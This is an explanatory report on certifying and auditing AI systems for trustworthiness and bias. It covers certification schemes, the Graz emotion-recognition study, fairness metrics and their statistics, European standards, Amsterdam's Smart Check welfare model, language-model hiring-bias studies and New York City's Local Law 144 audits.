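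The ratings depend on how the system is used. RIOT got "medium" for fairness because misreading a face has little effect on anyone's rights. Penhallow's program would deserve "high", since a low score can lose someone a job. The assessor analyses in detail only the dimensions with a significant risk, so a supplier who describes its product as a harmless sorting aid could avoid the hardest part of the assessment.

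For each remaining dimension, the assessor identifies the risks, sets objectives, chooses criteria for meeting them and gathers evidence. The evidence then has to support an argument that the system is good enough. For Penhallow, one such chain could run as follows:

- **Risk:** the program marks applicants down for career gaps.
- **Criterion:** in 1,000 pairs of CVs that differ only in a two-year gap, the gap lowers the average score by no more than two points out of 100.
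- **Evidence:** the test report and the CVs.
- **Argument:** the result meets the criterion, and meeting it keeps the risk acceptably low.

An examiner can challenge any link. For example, the CVs might all come from accountants, or two points might be enough to push an applicant from 20th place to 60th, where no recruiter will see her. Finally, the assessor looks for conflicts between dimensions. Deleting applicants' sex from the records, for instance, helps data protection but makes bias harder to test.

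### One scheme on sale and one on trial

TÜV Austria, a certification company, offers a certificate for individual systems called TRUSTED AI. *Trusted Artificial Intelligence* (Winter, Eder and colleagues, 2021) presented the approach, which at first covered only low-risk uses of supervised learning, in which a system learns from examples with known answers. According to Autischer and colleagues, the full assessment catalogue is not public, so outsiders cannot use it to repeat an assessment.

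TÜV Austria's approach differs from Fraunhofer's catalogue mainly in putting more weight on testing the finished product. *Functional trustworthiness of AI systems by statistically valid testing* (2023) describes the method. The assessor defines exactly which cases the system is for, sets a minimum performance based on the risk, and tests the final model on an independent random sample of those cases.

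Suppose the minimum for Penhallow is that the program must rank a qualified applicant above an unqualified one at least 90% of the time. In a random sample of 200 such pairs, it gets 92% right. The margin of error at the usual 95% confidence level is 1.96 × √(0.92 × 0.08 / 200), or about 3.8 percentage points. The true figure could be as low as 88%, so the test has not shown that the program meets the minimum. With 2,000 pairs and the same result, the margin shrinks to 1.2 points and the program passes. But if only 100 of those pairs involve applicants over 60, the margin for that group is more than five points, so the result for a small group can be in doubt even when the overall result is convincing.

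The scheme is now in commercial use. A press release, APA-OTS's *Vertrauenswürdige KI* (2026), advertises it through TRUSTIFAI, a joint venture of TÜV Austria, the Johannes Kepler University Linz and a software research centre. Clients can buy services ranging from a first gap analysis to technical inspections. TÜV Austria then issues the certificate, so the certifier part-owns the company that helps clients prepare. The release mentions numerous projects but not the number of systems that failed.

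*Context-specific certification of AI systems* (Brogle, Kallina and colleagues, 2025) proposes outside certification of individual systems until regulation catches up, and describes a pilot in the financial industry. This was probably the 2023 pilot at ATB Financial, a bank in Alberta, Canada. The system there suggested to bank staff what to discuss next with a customer.

RAI Institute's *Responsible AI Certification Scheme Successfully Piloted with SCC, ATB and FAIRLY AI* describes a pilot assessment in three phases. The institute, a non-profit with its own certification scheme, adapted its questions to the AI system, reviewed answers and documents from ATB, the bank involved, and scored them. Fairly AI, a company, helped test controls that needed more expertise. The system received a provisional certificate.

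According to the Standards Council of Canada's *AI accreditation pilot lessons learned report* (2024), the scheme had about 100 questions, some of which did not apply to this system, and the institute adjusted the scores it required because it considered the system low-risk. The scheme had no formal auditor. The bank was also a member of the institute and had built up its responsible-AI work with the institute's support, although the institute could not coach it during the pilot. The pilot helped the institute find unclear questions, and it removed or changed about five. But the pilot is weak evidence that the scheme can distinguish good systems from bad ones, because it covered only one, well-prepared client.

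### The Graz emotion-recognition study

The Graz researchers' work on RIOT is more informative because they published their results in detail, including the failures. In their first attempt they had to rely on documents, and the original developers were no longer maintaining the software. They concluded that the system's reliability could be certified after better testing and documentation, but that its fairness could not, because nobody had defined which groups to compare or how.

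For the second attempt, Autischer, Waxnegger and Kowald (2026) rebuilt the emotion-recognition software so that they could test and change it (*Self-Certification of High-Risk AI Systems*). Their baseline version, a copy of the original design, classified each face as angry, afraid, calm or surprised. It was right for 53.88% of the validation images, about twice as often as random guessing.

Tests then revealed a problem that was not visible in the accuracy figures. The baseline's average confidence, the probability it gave to its chosen answer, was about 27%, barely above the 25% that each of the four emotions would get if all were rated equally likely. Its entropy, a measure of how evenly a model spreads its probabilities, was 1.38, close to the maximum of 1.39 for four options.

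The researchers built a larger network, added a third collection of photographs and labelled the faces by sex, race and age. They also trained the system on altered images, including blurred faces and faces with shapes across them to imitate head coverings. The improved version was right for 68.19% of the test images, with an average confidence of 78.7%. Its accuracy fell to 54.89% on blurred images but stayed above 66% for every other alteration. It also varied between groups:

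| Comparison | Most accurate for | Least accurate for | Gap in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sex | Women, 69.78% | Men, 66.22% | 3.56 |
| Race | White people, nearly 70% | African-American people, 62% | 7.85 |
| Age | People under 70, above 68% | People of 70 and over, 45.61% | More than 22 |

The researchers judged that the improved system met the catalogue's requirements for reliability and fairness. They had rated two other dimensions, autonomy and data protection, as medium risk but skipped them for lack of time. They also stressed that they had assessed their own system and that the result did not amount to compliance with the AI Act.

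### How far the Graz verdict holds

The finding about confidence is weaker than it looks because Autischer and colleagues do not explain how they calculated confidence. Developers usually convert a model's raw outputs into probabilities with softmax, a formula that is sensitive to the size of the outputs. Raw outputs of 0.1, 0, 0 and 0 give the first emotion a probability of 27%, whereas 5, 0, 0 and 0 give it 98%. The baseline's training method rewarded the right proportions between outputs and ignored their size. If the researchers used softmax, the baseline's 27% confidence may partly result from the conversion. The improved version's training method directly rewards a high probability for the right answer, which would raise confidence even without better judgement.

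The baseline may also not have been a faithful copy of the original. The researchers reported about 1,700 adjustable parameters for the baseline, but their earlier paper listed 15,640 for the original. A fault found in the copy may therefore not have been present in the system that visitors to RIOT encountered.

The researchers count the rise in confidence to 78.7% as an improvement, but higher confidence is only better if the model is right correspondingly often. This match between confidence and accuracy is known as calibration. *Towards Certification of Uncertainty Calibration Under Adversarial Attacks* names two common measures of it, the Brier score and the expected calibration error. For the second, an examiner sorts the predictions into bands by confidence and compares each band's average confidence with its accuracy:

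ECE = Σ (n_b / N) × |accuracy_b − confidence_b|

Here n_b is the number of predictions in band b and N is the total. The result is always at least as large as the gap between overall confidence and overall accuracy. If both Graz figures come from the same test images, the improved system is overconfident, with a calibration error of at least 10.5 percentage points. The baseline was underconfident by about 27 points. If the researchers averaged confidence only over correct answers, the comparison is invalid, and a reader cannot tell whether the system is overconfident. Overconfidence would matter a great deal for Penhallow, because a recruiter is more likely to follow a confident score.

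The 14-point gain in accuracy is also uncertain. The researchers tested the two versions on different images, so some of the gain may come from easier photographs. The comparisons between groups are more reliable because they concern one version of the system. However, the researchers assigned people to groups using FairFace, a program that estimates race, sex and age from a photograph, and its mistakes could obscure or exaggerate the gaps.

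The result for people over 70 is the hardest to reconcile with a pass in fairness. The researchers explained that they could not find more photographs of older people, and that older people were not the installation's main audience. They added that this problem would have to be solved before the system could be certified for other uses. Judging a system by its intended use is reasonable, but nothing suggests that the installation turned older visitors away. The next buyer would not learn of this known weakness from a certificate that recorded only a pass in fairness.

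### What documents and tests each reveal

The two Graz studies show why an examiner needs both documents and tests. The documents alone were enough to show that the original developers had never compared groups, but it took a test to show how poorly the improved system read older faces.

At Penhallow, a test could show that women score lower than equally qualified men. But the examiner would need records to learn that the training data came from an employer that rarely hired people with career gaps, or that a manager saw the lower scores and released the program anyway. Those records may not exist. Verma, Padh and Thelisson (2025) report in *Can AI be Auditable?* that many AI developers, under pressure to move fast, regard documentation as time-consuming and optional.

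### Who sets the pass mark

Even with good evidence, someone has to choose a threshold before a system can pass or fail. The Graz researchers required an accuracy of at least 60% and called the gaps by sex and race acceptable, but cited no outside source for either judgement. If they had limited gaps to five percentage points, their system would have failed on race, while a limit of ten would have let it pass on race but still fail on age.

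Even with better statistics, someone must still choose what failure rate is acceptable. *Bounding the Black Box* (2026) proposes a method for certifying an upper limit on how often a system fails, and demonstrates it on automatic emergency braking. According to the paper, a full validation would have to compare this limit with an independently set threshold.

For now, the organisations that award certificates largely write their own rules. Know Center, the research company where two of the three Graz researchers work, now has its own seal of quality. Its *Trustworthy AI Assessment Guideline* (2026) bases the award on principles that include fairness and human oversight, but also economic viability and "digital humanism". Another certifier could choose different principles or weigh them differently.

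If Penhallow's program scores women six points lower than equally qualified men, it fails under a five-point limit and passes under an eight-point limit. The hospital group should therefore ask what the limit was, who chose it, and whether they chose it before seeing the result.

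## Measuring bias

The hospital group can ask which limit Penhallow's examiner applied, but a limit means little until someone has chosen what to measure. Women and men can differ in their average scores, in the share who pass, or in the share of good applicants whom the program wrongly rejects. A program can look fair on one of these measures and unfair on another. ISO/IEC TR 24027 (2021), a technical report on bias, states that no single metric corresponds to fairness and that choosing one for a given context is the main challenge.

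### Selection rates and the four-fifths rule

The simplest measure only requires counting. Suppose the hospital group's recruiters read only the CVs that score 70 or more. In a trial, 120 of 400 men and 46 of 200 women reach that mark. A group's selection rate is the number selected divided by the number who applied, so the rates are 30% for men and 23% for women. The impact ratio is one group's selection rate divided by the rate of the most-selected group:

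impact ratio = 0.23 / 0.30 = 0.77

US federal agencies adopted the four-fifths rule in 1978, in guidelines on how employers select staff. Under this rule, an impact ratio below 0.8 generally counts as evidence that a selection procedure puts a group at a disadvantage. Penhallow's program has a ratio below 0.8. But if just two more women had scored 70, the ratio would have been exactly 0.8 and the program would have passed.

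A confidence interval shows how much of the result could be chance. The usual method works with the logarithm of the ratio:

standard error = √(1/120 − 1/400 + 1/46 − 1/200) = 0.15

95% interval = 0.77 × e^(±1.96 × 0.15) = 0.57 to 1.03

The trial is therefore compatible with a program that treats men and women alike, and with one that selects women at little more than half the men's rate. Reporting only the 0.77 makes the result look more certain than it is, while reporting only that the difference is "not statistically significant" may hide a serious bias. The trial was too small to settle the question, so the examiner should ask for more data.

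In large samples, by contrast, a program can pass the rule despite a statistically significant gap. Suppose it selects 6,000 of 20,000 men and 5,400 of 20,000 women. The ratio of the women's rate to the men's is 0.9, which passes, but the 95% interval runs from 0.87 to 0.93, so chance is a very poor explanation for the gap. At the men's rate, the program would have selected 600 more women. Under the 1978 guidelines, a difference small enough to pass the rule could still count against an employer if it was statistically and practically significant, and a larger one might not count if it came from small numbers.

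The ratio also depends on how selective the customer is. Suppose men's and women's scores each follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 15 points, and women score three points lower on average. If an employer sets a pass mark that half the men reach, 42% of women reach it and the ratio is 0.84. If another employer's pass mark is one that only 5% of men reach, about 3.25% of women reach it and the ratio drops to 0.65. The same program would pass for the first employer and fail for the second, so an examiner needs to know the pass marks customers actually use.

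### Error rates and calibration

Selection rates take no account of who can do the job. Other measures do, by comparing the program's choices with the applicants' real suitability:

| Measure | Formula, calculated for each group |
|---|---|
| True-positive rate | Qualified applicants selected ÷ all qualified applicants |
| False-positive rate | Unqualified applicants selected ÷ all unqualified applicants |
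| Precision | Qualified applicants selected ÷ all applicants selected |
| Calibration | Qualified applicants with a given score ÷ all applicants with that score |

ISO/IEC TR 24027 uses the term "equality of opportunity" for equal true-positive rates and "predictive equality" for equal false-positive rates. A system that achieves both satisfies "equalized odds". If Y = 1 means that an applicant is qualified, Ŷ = 1 means that the program selects her, and A is her group, the condition is:

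P(Ŷ = 1 | Y = y, A = women) = P(Ŷ = 1 | Y = y, A = men), for y = 0 and y = 1

Calibration between groups starts from the score, S, and asks how often it turns out to be right:

P(Y = 1 | S = s, A = women) = P(Y = 1 | S = s, A = men), for every score s

If 60% of the men who score 70 are qualified but 75% of the women with that score are, the program is miscalibrated, and a woman has to be better than a man to get the same score.

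All these measures depend on knowing who was qualified, and Penhallow mostly does not know. It can find out how well the hired applicants did, but not how the rejected ones would have done. ISO/IEC describes the same problem in parole decisions, where nobody can observe whether the people who stayed in prison would have reoffended. Penhallow could ask experienced recruiters to judge a sample of rejected CVs. But if those recruiters share the old employer's dislike of career gaps, they will mark good applicants as unqualified, and the program will appear accurate when it makes the same mistake. Selection rates can be calculated without knowing who was qualified, which is a good reason to report them even when better measures seem available.

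### Why a program cannot pass every test

In most cases an examiner has to choose among the measures, because it is mathematically impossible for a program to pass on all of them.

The obstacle is the base rate, the share of a group that is qualified. Suppose that 50% of the applicants in group A are qualified and 30% of those in group B. The program has a precision of 0.8 and a true-positive rate of 0.6 in both groups, so it looks even-handed. With 1,000 applicants in each group, the counts are:

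| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Qualified | 500 | 300 |
| Qualified and selected (60%) | 300 | 180 |
| All selected (so that 80% are qualified) | 375 | 225 |
| Unqualified and selected | 75 | 45 |
| All unqualified | 500 | 700 |
| False-positive rate | 15% | 6.4% |

An unqualified applicant in group A is more than twice as likely to get through as one in group B. No adjustment can remove this gap while the other figures stay the same, because they determine it completely. If b is the base rate:

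false-positive rate = true-positive rate × (1 − precision) / precision × b / (1 − b)

Alexandra Chouldechova published this relation in 2017, in a study of software that predicts reoffending. In 2016, Jon Kleinberg, Sendhil Mullainathan and Manish Raghavan had proved a similar result for scores. If a score is calibrated in both groups, its average cannot be the same for qualified people in both groups and also the same for unqualified people in both groups, unless prediction is perfect or the groups have equal base rates.

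The program in the example also fails the four-fifths rule, because its selection rates of 22.5% and 37.5% give a ratio of 0.6, well below the required 0.8. If the examiner required a false-positive rate of 15% in both groups, the program would select 105 unqualified people from group B instead of 45. Its precision for group B would fall to 63%, and recruiters might learn to distrust its recommendations for that group.

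Choosing a measure of bias requires deciding which error matters most. For a qualified applicant, the worst error is that their application is never read, which favours comparing true-positive rates. An employer who pays for every interview will care more about precision. If past discrimination shaped the base rates, equal selection rates may be the better aim, because a program with equal error rates can still reproduce an unfair judgement of who is qualified. A supplier allowed to choose its measure after the test can often find one that it passes.

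### What the standards ask for

Both ISO/IEC documents on bias address this problem by having the organisation choose early. TR 24027 is a technical report, so its advice is not binding. It suggests that before testing, an organisation can name the relevant groups, select and justify the metrics, and set the allowable difference between groups, which it calls "delta". The system counts as sufficiently fair if the groups differ by less than delta. The report gives no value for delta, and its list of metrics includes neither calibration nor the four-fifths rule.

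ISO/IEC's *Treatment of unwanted bias in classification and regression machine learning tasks* (TS 12791), a technical specification published in November 2024, goes further by setting firm requirements. According to its final draft, an organisation must set its acceptance criteria before it evaluates the system, justify them in writing and express any limits on outputs as numbers. The test data must represent the people the system will process and be separate from the training data. The organisation must test the data, the model and the whole system, including unusual inputs for each group at risk. If accuracy differs between groups, it must tell those affected and explain why.

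A certification body can check all of this, but Penhallow could still choose a generous limit because the specification lets organisations set their own.

Article 10 of the AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to examine their data for possible biases and to take appropriate measures against them. *Standardised bias?* points out that the article leaves much of the technical detail to standards bodies. The standard prEN 18283 should supply that detail. According to DIN's *Concepts, measures and requirements for managing bias in AI systems* (2026), it will cover bias from the data and from design choices, such as which algorithm to use.

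Davenport (2025), who convenes the drafting group, outlined the contents of the draft bias standard as of June 2025 in *CEN–CENELEC JTC21 and the EU AI Act Article 10 (Data)*. The heading on measures of bias carried the note "help welcomed". In October 2025 the European standards bodies agreed to speed up their most delayed drafts and have the AI Act standards ready by the end of 2026 (CEN-CENELEC, *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards*, 2025). A working draft of the bias standard went out for comment in March 2026 (CEN-CENELEC, *European standards supporting the AI Act*), but DIN lists a further draft for November, so the standard looks unlikely to be finished by the end of December.

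### Missing data on race and disability

Penhallow would need to know which applicants are disabled to calculate an impact ratio for them, but CVs rarely include this. The missing information could hide a lot of discrimination. *Before a Human Reads the Name* (Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues, 2026) cites a review of field experiments in which employers discriminated against disabled and older candidates at least as severely as against ethnic minorities. It also cites an experiment in which the language model GPT-4 ranked a CV lower when it listed awards related to disability.

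The best remedy is to ask applicants which group they belong to, on a voluntary form that recruiters never see. But some will not answer, and members of one group may refuse more often than those of another, because people who fear discrimination have good reason to leave the form blank.

A supplier can instead infer the missing labels, for instance ethnicity from surnames, or from photographs as Autischer and colleagues did for their emotion-recognition system. Wrong labels tend to make bias look smaller. Suppose a program selects 30% of one group and 22.5% of another group of the same size, a ratio of 0.75. If the labelling software puts one in five people in the wrong group, regardless of score, the measured rates become 28.5% and 24%. The ratio rises to 0.84, and the program passes the four-fifths rule only because of the labelling errors. An examiner can estimate the error rate by comparing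 inferred labels with self-reported ones from a sample of applicants, and then correct for it. That correction fails if the software makes more mistakes for some kinds of applicant than for others.

Testers can also work without real applicants or their personal data. They take one CV, make copies that differ only in a name or another cue, and compare the scores, which isolates the effect of the cue. However, the system may not associate the cue with the group the tester intended. When Keita and colleagues checked their own test CVs, four language models identified the Arab, Asian, Black and Hispanic versions almost every time, but the Native American versions only 48% of the time and the White versions 8%. The test also misses the effect of anything that differs between real groups but not between the copies. For example, it would not detect a penalty for career gaps, because all the copies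 have the same gaps.

### The wider legal basis for sensitive data

European suppliers have long had a legal reason not to collect such data. EU data protection law treats data on ethnic origin and health, including disability, as special categories that organisations may process only in limited circumstances. Sex and age are not special categories, which is one reason bias tests cover them more often.

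The AI Act originally made an exception only for providers of high-risk systems. The Digital Omnibus replaced it with a broader Article 4a. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026) explains that the exception now also covers organisations that use high-risk systems, and providers and users of other AI systems and models. The extension to users matters for hiring because employers usually hold the applicants' records. If the hospital group meets the conditions, it could now collect data on its applicants' ethnicity to check how Penhallow's program treats them.

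An organisation may process the data only if this is "strictly necessary" to detect or correct bias, a higher standard than the Commission had proposed, and only if synthetic or anonymous data would not work. It must secure the data and delete it once it has corrected the bias. According to Orrick, the safeguards also limit sharing the data with others. An examiner may therefore find that the data behind an old bias report no longer exists, or that she can watch Penhallow run the calculation but cannot take a copy of the data to repeat it.

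Article 4a also does not require bias testing. A company that finds the conditions too uncertain can choose not to collect the data, and a standard is unlikely to clarify those conditions soon. Davenport explained that the drafting group had left the original exception out of its work, partly because it was a permission rather than a requirement, and partly because nobody knew how to standardise a phrase like "strictly necessary".

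### Small and overlapping groups

A program can treat women and ethnic minorities each fairly on average and still disadvantage women from ethnic minorities. Both ISO/IEC documents therefore tell organisations to consider overlapping groups. But groups shrink quickly as characteristics are combined, and in a small group one selection can change whether the group passes. Suppose 12 of the 200 women in Penhallow's trial are over 50 and from an ethnic minority. If the program selects two of them, their selection rate is 0.56 of the men's, and if it selects three, the figure is 0.83.

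An examiner needs about 850 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between rates of 30% and 24%. Penhallow could reach that number by pooling data from several customers over a year or two, but this would mix different jobs and several versions of the program, and averaging could hide a bias in the latest version.

Testing many groups also produces false alarms. If an examiner makes twenty independent comparisons at the usual 5% significance level, a fair program has a 64% chance of showing at least one significant difference. Requiring stronger evidence for each comparison can correct for this, but it makes a real bias against a small group even harder to find. An examiner can reduce the problem by naming in advance the few groups most at risk and treating any other finding as a reason for a new test.

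### Smart Check: bias that changed in use

Even a large, well-labelled test shows only how a system treats the people in that test. Amsterdam learned this with Smart Check, a system that selected welfare applications for further investigation. According to the Dutch government's Algorithm Register, Smart Check was trained on historical data and used 15 data points about each application.

Amsterdam took more care than many others. According to Lighthouse Reports, an investigative newsroom, Rotterdam never tested whether its fraud model flagged vulnerable groups too often, and the French social security agency CNAF never audited its model for bias. Amsterdam tested its model, found bias and revised the model. The city's analysis before the pilot showed that the revised model treated groups more equally than existing practice did on almost all sensitive characteristics, such as age, nationality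 and country of birth. The Pulitzer Center reports that Paul de Koning, the consultant who managed the pilot, believed the promising early results had vindicated the team's approach.

In the live pilot, however, some biases remained, including one against women, and the city scrapped the system, according to the Rainforest Journalism Fund's summary of an investigation by *MIT Technology Review*, Lighthouse Reports and the newspaper *Trouw*. The Digital Speaker's commentary *Amsterdam’s AI Welfare Dream Just Became a Nightmare* says that the system at first unfairly targeted migrants and men, and later Dutch nationals and women.

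The developers had reweighted the training data, giving some past cases more influence than others. This can balance a model's errors on past cases, but it doesn't guarantee the same balance for new applicants whose circumstances differ. The correction may also have gone too far, or chance may have played a part in the pilot. Whatever the cause, a certificate based on the pre-pilot analysis would have been wrong within months.

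A limited pilot with its own bias test is the best protection, and Amsterdam's worked in that the city stopped in time. TS 12791 requires organisations to define when they will repeat their tests, and warns that moving a system to a new population can change its bias. But a pilot involves real people, and the system may treat some of them unfairly before anyone notices. Penhallow has a further difficulty because its customers run the live system and may not send back the results.

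### Data that the client chose

An examiner who accepts the client's test data also accepts the client's decisions about what to include. Some of these can reverse a result without anyone falsifying a number. Suppose the hospital group uses Penhallow's program for nurses and for managers:

| | Women selected | Men selected | Women's rate ÷ men's rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nurses | 120 of 300 (40%) | 60 of 100 (60%) | 0.67 |
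| Managers | 10 of 100 (10%) | 45 of 300 (15%) | 0.67 |
| Both together | 130 of 400 (32.5%) | 105 of 400 (26.25%) | 1.24 |

The program disadvantages women in both jobs. Women have a higher selection rate than men in the combined figures because most of them applied for the job that selects a larger share of its applicants. Statisticians call this Simpson's paradox, and TR 24027 lists it among the sources of bias in data. If Penhallow reports only the bottom row, it passes the four-fifths rule, because the men's rate is 0.81 of the women's.

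The examiner's best option is to take a random sample from the complete records herself, and to decide how to divide the results before she sees them. She might also add her own test CVs. But she can only sample what the client has kept. If Penhallow's software discards CVs it cannot read, and it fails more often on CVs from abroad, more of those applicants will be missing from the records and from any sample she draws.

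### Models that write text

Suppose Penhallow adds a language model that writes a four-sentence summary of each CV for the recruiter. The model doesn't select or reject anyone, so it has no selection rate, but an unenthusiastic sentence could still keep an applicant from getting an interview. The final draft of TS 12791 covers such systems only briefly. It suggests standard benchmarks and "counterfactual prompts", in which the tester changes the group in the prompt and compares the outcomes.

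Researchers often measure bias by asking a model for a decision and counting how its answers differ between groups. Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026), in *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, gave 14 models pairs of applications for real US job postings. The applications in each pair were identical except for a distinctively Black or White name, and the model had to answer "yes" or "no" to a phone screen. With 24,024 pairs per model, the study could detect very small gaps. GPT-3.5-turbo, from 2023, answered "yes" 2.12 percentage points more often for applications with White names. The 13 later models showed either no clear gap or a gap of up to 3.01 points in favour of Black names.

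The researchers suggest that developers' later training methods reversed the bias. That explanation is plausible but rests on a single model from 2023. The result also shows that the four-fifths rule can miss small gaps, since a gap of 2.12 percentage points breaks the rule only if the model accepts fewer than about 11% of the White-named applicants.

Vohra and Ravikiran (2026) found in *The Audit Decides the Verdict* that the form of the question matters. They sent 40,726 requests to five recent models, asking them to rate applications one at a time, accept or reject them, or rank four together. None of the 36 planned comparisons between demographic groups remained significant after correction for multiple testing. However, the order of the list had a measurable effect, with applications at the top gaining about a tenth of a place, at least as much as the largest demographic difference in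 the rankings.

The models could also usually identify the standard kind of test, in which applications differ only in the names. They ranked four such applications equal every time and, when asked an open question about the purpose of the request, answered in 89% of cases that it was a fairness or bias test. They also ranked applications equal if only a hobby differed, so a tie is not evidence of how a model would treat real applicants. To avoid this problem, Vohra and Ravikiran varied the quality of the applications and balanced the names across many lists. The models then described the request as a fairness test in only 2% of cases.

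A finding of no bias is only as reliable as the test's ability to detect bias. Vohra and Ravikiran checked their test by planting artificial disparities in the data. It estimated a disparity of 0.50 as 0.48, but its interval for a disparity of 0.10 ran from −0.07 to 0.22, so it could not distinguish a small bias from none. Their prompts were also short, which may have hidden bias that appears in realistic use. Keita and colleagues describe a 2025 study by Karvonen and Marks in which instructions to avoid bias stopped working once the prompt included realistic context, and interview rates then favoured Black and female candidates by up to 12 points. Penhallow's examiner should therefore use the product's own prompts and plant a disparity of the size she needs to rule out.

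A model's bias can also differ from one type of output to another. Keita and colleagues produced twelve versions of each of 2,484 CVs and asked five models to estimate a salary, recommend jobs and write a short rationale. All five gave the male versions an average salary 1% to 3% higher. The job lists for men leaned only slightly towards management, and the rationales described women as warmer and less forceful. By contrast, Gao and colleagues had found that most models released since 2024 favoured women in yes-or-no decisions.

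Much of this came from the test material, which used words like "empathetic" in the female versions and "decisive" in the male ones. When both versions had the same wording, the male name, title and pronouns still raised the salary in three of four models playing an ordinary recruiter, but in only one of four playing a senior expert. An examiner who read only the rationales might have blamed the model for repeating adjectives that the testers had supplied.

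In *Bias in the Tails*, the study closest to Penhallow's new feature, Nghiem, Nguyen-Le and colleagues (2026) had four models write nearly a million CV summaries, each with three factual sentences and one that assessed the applicant's fit for the job. Each CV appeared under eight names that suggested different combinations of race and sex. The facts barely changed with the name, but the assessments sometimes did, mostly in a small number of extreme cases. Those changes altered decisions in a simulated hiring process. No group consistently gained or lost, so comparing group averages would have shown little sign of a problem.

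Ordinary yes-or-no tests hide the same instability. GPT-3.5-turbo gave the two applicants different answers in 1,396 of the pairs that Gao and colleagues tested. It favored the applicant with the White name in 953 of these pairs and the applicant with the Black name in 443, and the gap of 2.12 points reflects only the difference between those two numbers. If it had favored each applicant 698 times, the gap would have been zero, even though the name would have changed just as many decisions.

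An examiner can measure this directly by counting how often changing the name changes the decision. Because a language model may answer the same request differently when asked again, she also has to repeat some requests with the same name, as Nghiem and colleagues did, and compare the two rates. If the decision changes in 6% of cases with a new name and in 2% with the same name, the name probably accounts for the other four percentage points.

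## New York City's compulsory bias audits

Since July 2023, employers in New York City have needed a recent independent bias audit to use certain hiring tools. *Null Compliance* (Wright, Muenster and colleagues, 2024) describes this as the first such requirement anywhere for commercial systems. The city council passed the law, Local Law 144, in November 2021. The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection (DCWP) wrote the detailed rule and enforces it.

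An auditor calculates a set of figures, and the employer publishes a summary of them. The auditors are not certification bodies, since they need no accreditation and issue no certificate.

### Which tools the law covers

The law and the rule both appear in the City of New York's *Local Law 144 of 2021, Automated Employment Decision Tools* (2021). They apply to tools that use AI, machine learning, statistical modelling or data analytics to produce a simple output, such as a score, a ranking or a recommendation, for screening job applicants or candidates for promotion. The tool must also "substantially assist or replace" human judgement. Under the rule, it does so only if the employer

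- relies on the output alone,
- gives the output more weight than any other criterion, or
- uses the output to overrule a conclusion from other factors, including a person's decision.

The same program can therefore need an audit at one employer and not at another. If one of Penhallow's New York customers interviews only people from the top 20 of the ranking, it needs an audit. If a second customer tells its lawyers that recruiters give the score no more weight than work experience, it doesn't need one, even if its recruiters rarely open a CV from the bottom of the list. The law binds employers and employment agencies, but not suppliers such as Penhallow.

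Many employers seem to have taken the second customer's position. ION Analytics' *NYC AI Audit Law* quotes a lawyer with several clients who dropped their audit plans after reading the final definition. These clients argued that their staff had enough say in the decisions.

### What the auditor calculates

If a tool selects applicants or sorts them into classes, the auditor calculates the selection rate and impact ratio for men and women, for each racial or ethnic group, and for each combination of sex and race or ethnicity. The auditor also counts the people whose sex or ethnicity is unknown. The law does not require the auditor to look at age or disability.

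For a tool that gives scores, she replaces the selection rate with a "scoring rate", the share of a group that scores above the median of the whole sample. This can make a program look fairer than it is in use. In the earlier example where women score three points lower on average, the ratio of women's pass rate to men's is 0.65 at a pass mark that only 5% of men reach. An employer who reads the top 20 of 400 applications chooses at about that level. But with equal numbers of men and women, 54% of men and 46% of women would score above the median, so the audit would report a ratio of 0.85.

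The auditor may leave a group out of the impact ratios if it makes up less than 2% of the data. Ratios for such small groups are unreliable, so the exception is reasonable, but it can remove the worst result. The city's worked example has 2,571 applicants with a known sex and ethnicity. The only combined group with a ratio below 0.8 is Native American women, at 0.79. Seventeen of them applied, or 0.7% of the total, so the auditor could leave them out and every remaining ratio would be above 0.8.

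### Whose data the auditor uses

The audit should normally use historical data, meaning records of how the tool assessed real applicants or employees. Employers that use the same tool can pool their records and share one audit. An employer may rely on a pooled audit if it contributed its own data or has never used the tool.

Pooling employers' records gives the auditor larger groups, but it can hide a problem at one employer. Suppose a New York publisher lets Penhallow's program reject everyone below a cut-off. The program passes 30% of the publisher's 400 male applicants and 23% of its 200 female applicants, a ratio of 0.77. The publisher then pools its records with those of a retailer where the program passes 30% of 5,000 men and 28.5% of 5,000 women. The combined ratio is 0.94, and the publisher can post that figure on its website.

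If there is too little historical data for a "statistically significant" audit, an auditor may use test data instead, such as CVs written for the purpose. The published summary must then explain why the auditor used test data and where it came from. The term "statistically significant" leaves much to the auditor's judgment, because it describes a result rather than a data set.

### Independence, publication and the missing pass mark

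An auditor does not count as independent if she has helped use, develop or distribute the tool. During the audit, she also may not work for the employer or the supplier, or have a direct or material indirect financial interest in either. She must also be capable of objective and impartial judgement, but the rule requires no qualification.

The employer must post a summary of the latest audit on its website before it uses the tool. It must also tell applicants who live in the city that it will use the tool, at least ten business days before doing so. An audit is valid for one year.

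Local Law 144 sets no pass mark, so an employer whose audit shows an impact ratio of 0.5 can publish that number and keep using the tool without breaking this law. Other discrimination laws still apply, and a rejected applicant or a federal agency can use a low ratio as evidence under them. The city can fine an employer up to $500 for a first violation and $1,500 for each later one, and each day of use counts separately. Wright and colleagues put the theoretical maximum at $547,500 a year and point out that a discrimination case can cost far more. An employer with a bad result may therefore risk less money by breaking the publication rule than by publishing the result.

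### How many employers published an audit

In October and November 2023, Wright and colleagues had 155 Cornell University students search for audits and notices as if they were looking for a job, spending up to half an hour on each employer. The 391 employers were a random sample from a list mostly of companies that had hired Cornell graduates, so professional jobs were probably over-represented. The researchers checked what the students found and then asked the employers whether the search had missed anything.

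| | Employers | Published an audit | Published a notice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advertising jobs in New York City | 267 | 14 (5%) | 12 (4%) |
| Not advertising jobs there | 124 | 4 (3%) | 1 (1%) |
| All | 391 | 18 (5%) | 13 (3%) |

The 95% of employers with no published audit did not necessarily break the law. Some may not use such a tool at all. Others may have decided that the law does not apply to theirs, or may have an audit that they have not published, and an outsider cannot tell these cases apart. The researchers can therefore count the employers that comply but not those that don't, a problem they call "null compliance". Of the 26 employers that replied to the researchers, 23 said that the law did not apply to them. One of the others used such tools elsewhere but had chosen not to use them for jobs in New York City, which counts as an effect of the law even though it produced no audit.

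The published results looked good, with only nine of 386 impact ratios below 0.8. (The paper also gives the share above 0.8 as 96%, which would mean about 15 were below.) Employers had left out another fifth of the ratios, mostly those of Indigenous groups, under the 2% exception.

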